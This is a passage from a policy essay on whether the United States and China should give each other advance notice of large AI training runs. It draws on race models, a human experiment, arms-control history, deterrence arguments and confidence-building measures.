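Even an accurate notice could do harm if it made the other side hurry. Suppose the United States tells China about a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Chinese officials who had feared a run ten times larger can relax. But if they had thought the Americans were far ahead, and now see that China's own next run will be almost as large, they may decide the race is winnable and cut short the safety tests on their next model. The effect depends on what the recipient believed beforehand, which the sender can't know.

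In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) say they think the first atomic bomb project favoured speed over safety partly because the Americans did not know how far Germany had got. They recount that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to delay the work for more calculations because he feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

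### Disclosure in models of a race

An early mathematical model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggested that secrecy was safer. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values winning at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

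If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the runner-up:

**safety level = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1**

With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. For two teams, the model's formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Bitter rivals, capability matters more (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | Milder rivals, capability matters less (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
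|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The last two rows matter most because real governments know at least something about their own capability. Openness makes bitter rivals more dangerous and milder rivals less dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model a state with a lower score can still get lucky, and a number *m* determines how much a lead is worth:

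**chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))**

(Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity.) A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 98% chance if *m* is 20. In this model, openness about capabilities lowers the risk of disaster unless *m* is so high that a small lead almost guarantees victory. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut corners, and the second effect is stronger only when *m* is that high.

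It is hard to say how high *m* is for AI. Grok 4 had the largest training run of known size but was not clearly better than its competitors, which suggests that the developer with the largest run does not reliably win. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, as most new AI models do. It would also be high if a small lead let one side automate its research and pull away, so the case for notice is stronger now than it would be close to that point.

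Both models treat the race as a single decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, which is less than 1. When the best AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that secretly goes from the safe speed to full speed gains this lead before its rival can respond:

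**secret lead = delay × (1 − *g*)**

With a delay of six months and *g* = 0.5, the cheating firm gains three months of full-speed progress. The longest delay the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's conditions to invented figures: safety research moves at half of full speed, a year of full-speed progress multiplies a firm's own profit by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 39%, and both firms discount future profits at 60% a year.

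| Yearly rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both firms can hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | None: they race even if they see everything |
| 0.27 | 12 weeks |
| 0.30 | 7 months |
| 0.40 | 2 years 3 months |
| 0.50 or more | Any delay |

A developer that trains a model for 90 days and releases it three months later can hide its progress for up to six months. At a rate of 0.27, that delay is too long for mutual restraint, and advance notice would remove most of it. Notice would not guarantee restraint, because the firms may still race if each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh's model probably understates the attraction of secrecy, since it assumes that an undeployed AI model earns nothing, whereas a real developer can use one to speed up its research. They wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States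 and China.

### People in a simulated race

Experiments with human players are rarer than models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or drew, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

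The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis of 338 players found that they responded more to each other than to the maximum risk. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were 80 to 90% higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker.

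The experiment suggests that the content of a notice matters, though it did not test disclosure, because Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary what the players could see. A notice that gives only FLOP, chips and dates shows how fast a developer is progressing, and a rival that is behind may respond by taking more risks. Including planned safety tests might encourage the rival to be cautious too, although that promise is easy to make and hard to check.

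### Openness that exposes a state

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a more general explanation for why states refuse to be open. It argues that monitoring that reveals enough to catch a cheat often reveals so much that the other side gains a military advantage. If no level of monitoring can do the first without the second, the states will not agree even when both would prefer to stop arming.

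Their starkest example is the United Nations inspections in Iraq. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide. A government that refused to declare its training runs might likewise have reasons other than hiding a bid for superintelligence, and its rivals might wrongly take the refusal as proof of one.

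Clever design can ease the conflict. When negotiating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such visits themselves. The final treaty allowed much more limited access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The sealed rooms and encrypted checks described in the last section have the same purpose. Coe and Vaynman also suggest giving access to a third party that both sides trust, which would report only whether a state is complying.

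Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are more pessimistic about AI. They compared 24 military technologies and found that agreements almost never emerged when the military version of a technology looked like the civilian one and the technology was widely used across the armed forces and the economy. They call this combination a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. Inspectors would need to look inside an AI system to learn its purpose, and might also learn about many other weapons and products that rely on it.

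Their argument is weaker against advance notice than against a limit on military AI. A notice rule that covers every run above a certain size does not require anyone to separate military runs from civilian ones. Cheating is also less tempting, because rivals are still training and a secret run gains mainly surprise, whereas under a ban it could put the cheat far ahead of rivals who had stopped. Governments could therefore accept less intrusive checks. But inspectors would still have to tell training from other uses of the same chips, and a cluster also used by the armed forces would be just as sensitive.

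Vaynman and Volpe prefer that states manage how others use such technologies rather than limit who has them, though they admit that this means responding after the damage is done. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 fits this advice better than notice of training runs does.

### Visibility for the sake of deterrence

Supporters of deterrence have a different reason for wanting rivals' projects to be visible. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. It describes responses that escalate from spying to covert tampering, open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. Such a threat is credible only if the state making it can find the project in time. The state also needs to tell the project from a data centre that runs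 a chatbot, or it may attack the wrong site.

In this view, the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and the inspected state benefits because its ordinary AI services are left alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory. Advance notice of 42 days would also let a worried government protest, ask for an inspection and threaten a response before the run began. If it discovered the run only two weeks before the end, it might think only an attack could stop the run in time.

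A state that expects sabotage has good reason not to disclose the co-ordinates and dates of its training runs. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so a developer might never realise that hackers had degraded its run. A schedule of the run's phases would help such hackers choose when to attack. The two sides could promise not to attack declared runs, but for those runs they would give up the threat on which this kind of deterrence depends.

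### Helping a rival

Many Americans who worry about China would object to giving Beijing anything. Their best argument is that notice would be unequal in practice. American companies face courts, journalists and employees who might expose a false statement, while a Chinese military laboratory could probably hide a run more easily. Chinese developers would learn from the form suggested earlier how large a run their competitors thought worth paying for, and how those competitors divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Chinese spies would learn when new weights would be ready to steal.

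Beijing can already learn a good deal from satellite images, building permits and the public remarks of executives such as Musk and Amodei. China's intelligence services presumably know more. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, one unknown flaw in the workplace messaging service Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies.

Outsiders know much less about training runs than about the data centres that house them, so a notice would tell them a run's size, dates and purpose. It would add little to what they need to aim a missile, unless the site was secret. The fear that a notice would help someone steal the model's weights is reasonable, since a thief would like to know when training ends. But better security would do more to prevent theft than keeping the date secret, because the model's release soon afterwards reveals that the weights exist.

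The United States would probably learn more from an exchange than China would, because American executives already talk freely about their plans. This answers part of the American objection, but gives China a reason to refuse.

### Why the weaker side prefers secrecy

A government that is behind its rivals also has reasons for secrecy. Britain opposed arms inspections between the world wars because they would have shown how weak it was. Its navy reported that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Coe and Vaynman explain that Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and that the French would have stopped relying on the guarantee if they had learned of this weakness. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kydd, which similarly finds that states seen as weak tend to arm in secret so that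 they can bargain better.

China could make this argument about training runs. Its developers have smaller known data centres than the Americans, and the United States restricts their supply of chips. If a notice listed the number and type of chips, American officials could tell whether those restrictions were working and which chips had got past them. Washington might then close the gaps. China's objection to announcing missile launches, that it would help foreign intelligence services, applies at least as well here. On this argument, equal disclosure favours the stronger state, because it learns where its rival is weak, while the weaker state learns mainly that it is behind.

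To make notice easier for the weaker side, the two governments could leave chip types off the form, or Washington could promise not to use the notices to enforce export controls, though Beijing might not believe the promise. Cryptographic proofs of the kind Dong described would protect a model's weights but would not hide a shortage of chips.

Vaynman and Volpe think China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. If that also holds for AI, China would become more willing to exchange notices as the gap closed. But models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that rivals cut corners on safety when they learn that the gap is narrow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing tends to promote secrecy. It may therefore be better to agree on advance notice while one side is still clearly ahead,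 even though the weaker side will then want more in return.

### Plans and budgets instead of observers

Advocates of confidence-building measures would start with whatever both sides can accept. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such measures have value beyond the information they produce, because negotiating them keeps diplomats talking about a contentious subject.

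Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to applying the Stockholm tradition to AI. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, sorts earlier proposals into two groups:

- **Technical measures:** system cards, which describe what a model can and cannot do, and watermarks that identify AI-generated material.
- **Measures between states:** unofficial dialogues, joint declarations on human control of weapons, crisis simulations, hotlines and shared reports of incidents.

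Neither group includes notice of training runs. Miotto's own proposal applies to weapons and equipment that contain AI and that the Vienna Document already covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft. He expects rival states to refuse software inspections, because they could expose weaknesses in the software, and to consider observation of military activities too intrusive.

Miotto thinks states might exchange plans, budgets and doctrines instead. The 2011 Vienna Document already calls for states to share their defence plans and, where available, estimates of research spending for the last two of the next five years. States could add what they plan to spend on military AI and which equipment will use it. They could also demonstrate new AI-equipped vehicles without revealing the algorithms. Miotto points out that between 2013 and 2016 the OSCE states adopted sixteen voluntary measures on cybersecurity,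 including exchanges of doctrines and strategies.

The Stockholm record is some evidence against Miotto's view of observers, since NATO and the Warsaw Pact admitted each other's officers. But relations between the two alliances were improving quickly, while Miotto is writing about a Europe in which Russia is at war with Ukraine. Software is also harder to show selectively than a field exercise.

If Miotto is right about which measures rivals will accept, the two-year forecast of data centres would be easier to negotiate than visits to a training run. The forecast resembles a defence plan, and outsiders can check it without entering the buildings. His budget exchange would be less useful for AI training, because private companies pay for most of the largest runs and their spending does not appear in any defence budget.

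### When a company gives the notice

Romansky notes that private companies lead AI development, which makes it harder to judge how far each state has got. A notice from a company removes some of this uncertainty, but if an American developer announces a commercial model, Chinese officials still do not know whether the Pentagon will buy it. The developer may not know either, because a military contract can come after training. By contrast, an army that announces an exercise speaks for the government that would order an attack.

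A government is likely to understate a threatening project, but a company that needs investors may exaggerate its next model. If the government passes on an inflated figure, it alarms a rival for no reason and loses credibility when the truth comes out, so it should check the company's reservations and rental contracts before forwarding the notice.

A company's notice can calm competitors at home as well as abroad, but only if they receive it. The abandoned American plan would have kept the reports confidential, so OpenAI would have learned nothing about Google's plans. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that each company could host evaluators from an outside group, such as the research organisation METR, to report on models it has not yet deployed. Each company would then have less reason to fear that a rival was secretly racing ahead.

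Competitors that share their plans can also agree to slow down for profit, so competition authorities might reasonably object to a detailed exchange. The evaluators could limit this risk by giving the dates and figures to the government alone and telling competitors only that a company was about to exceed an agreed pace.
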